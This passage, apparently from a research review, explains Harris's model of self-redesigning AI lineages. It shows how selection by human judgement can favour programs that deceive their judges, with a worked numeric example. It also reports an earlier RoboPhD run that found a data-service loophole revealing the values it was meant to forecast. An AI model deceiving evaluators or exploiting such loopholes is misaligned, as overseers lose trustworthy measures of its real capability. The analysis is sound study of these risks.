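### Selection for capability and deception

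Harris uses his main model to examine where repeated self-modification would lead in the long run. In standard models of biological evolution, small, random and roughly reversible mutations keep pushing a population off its fitness peak, so a lower, broader peak can win over a higher, narrower one. According to Harris's formula, if ten traits matter and mutations are a tenth as wide as the narrow peak, a peak twice as wide wins even when it is 20% lower.

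An AI system might instead redesign its successor completely. Harris therefore replaces the random walk with a tree of programs, in which each branch leads from a program to a successor it might design, and no path returns to an earlier program. A program's fitness is the amount of computing power that people give to its descendants.

Fitness in this model doesn't have to rise. A program could design a worse successor, which designs a worse one still. Long-run success depends on how well a program's whole line of descendants does. Suppose programs A and B each start with one unit of computing power. A triples its share in the first generation, but its descendants only maintain theirs. B stays level at first, and then its descendants double theirs every generation. After three generations, A's line has three units and B's has four. The temporary drops in the Darwin Gödel Machine's scores are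 a real case of short-term and long-term success differing.

Harris proves that fitness approaches the highest value any reachable program has if fitness has an upper limit and every program has at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy of itself, which preserves what it has achieved. In practice, an archive of old versions plays a similar role. But the proof doesn't cover properties other than fitness, or how long the process takes.

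Selection can favour deception when people award computing power by judgement and an AI system can mislead them. Harris shows that if fitness is the sum of real capability and successful deception, evolution selects for both. For example, suppose an honest program and a deceptive one both have a capability of 80, and deception adds 15 to the second one's fitness. If the deceptive line started as one in a thousand programs, it would be as numerous as the honest line after about 40 generations. This can happen even if honesty and capability don't conflict. If they did, a deceptive program with a capability of 75 and a bonus of 20 would beat even an honest one with a capability of 90.

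Harris suggests awarding computing power based on performance on well-defined tasks instead of human judgement. This would remove the reward for fooling a human judge, but an objective test can have loopholes too. Borthwick reports that an earlier RoboPhD run found a weakness in a data service that revealed the future values it was supposed to forecast. Harris's model is also limited because its programs can't communicate and don't change how they design successors in response to what people or other programs do.

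Harris's model doesn't predict the pattern in yeast, where joint gains gave way to trade-offs at the second mutation, because it treats fitness as a single number and one redesign can combine changes that would take yeast several mutations. CoEvoBench found the same early burst of progress as many evolution experiments, but it scored each agent on only one kind of task, so it couldn't detect a shift towards trade-offs. The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive may already hold the data to look for one. It keeps old agents much as Lenski's freezer keeps old bacteria, so researchers could test a whole line of descent on abilities that the search never rewarded.
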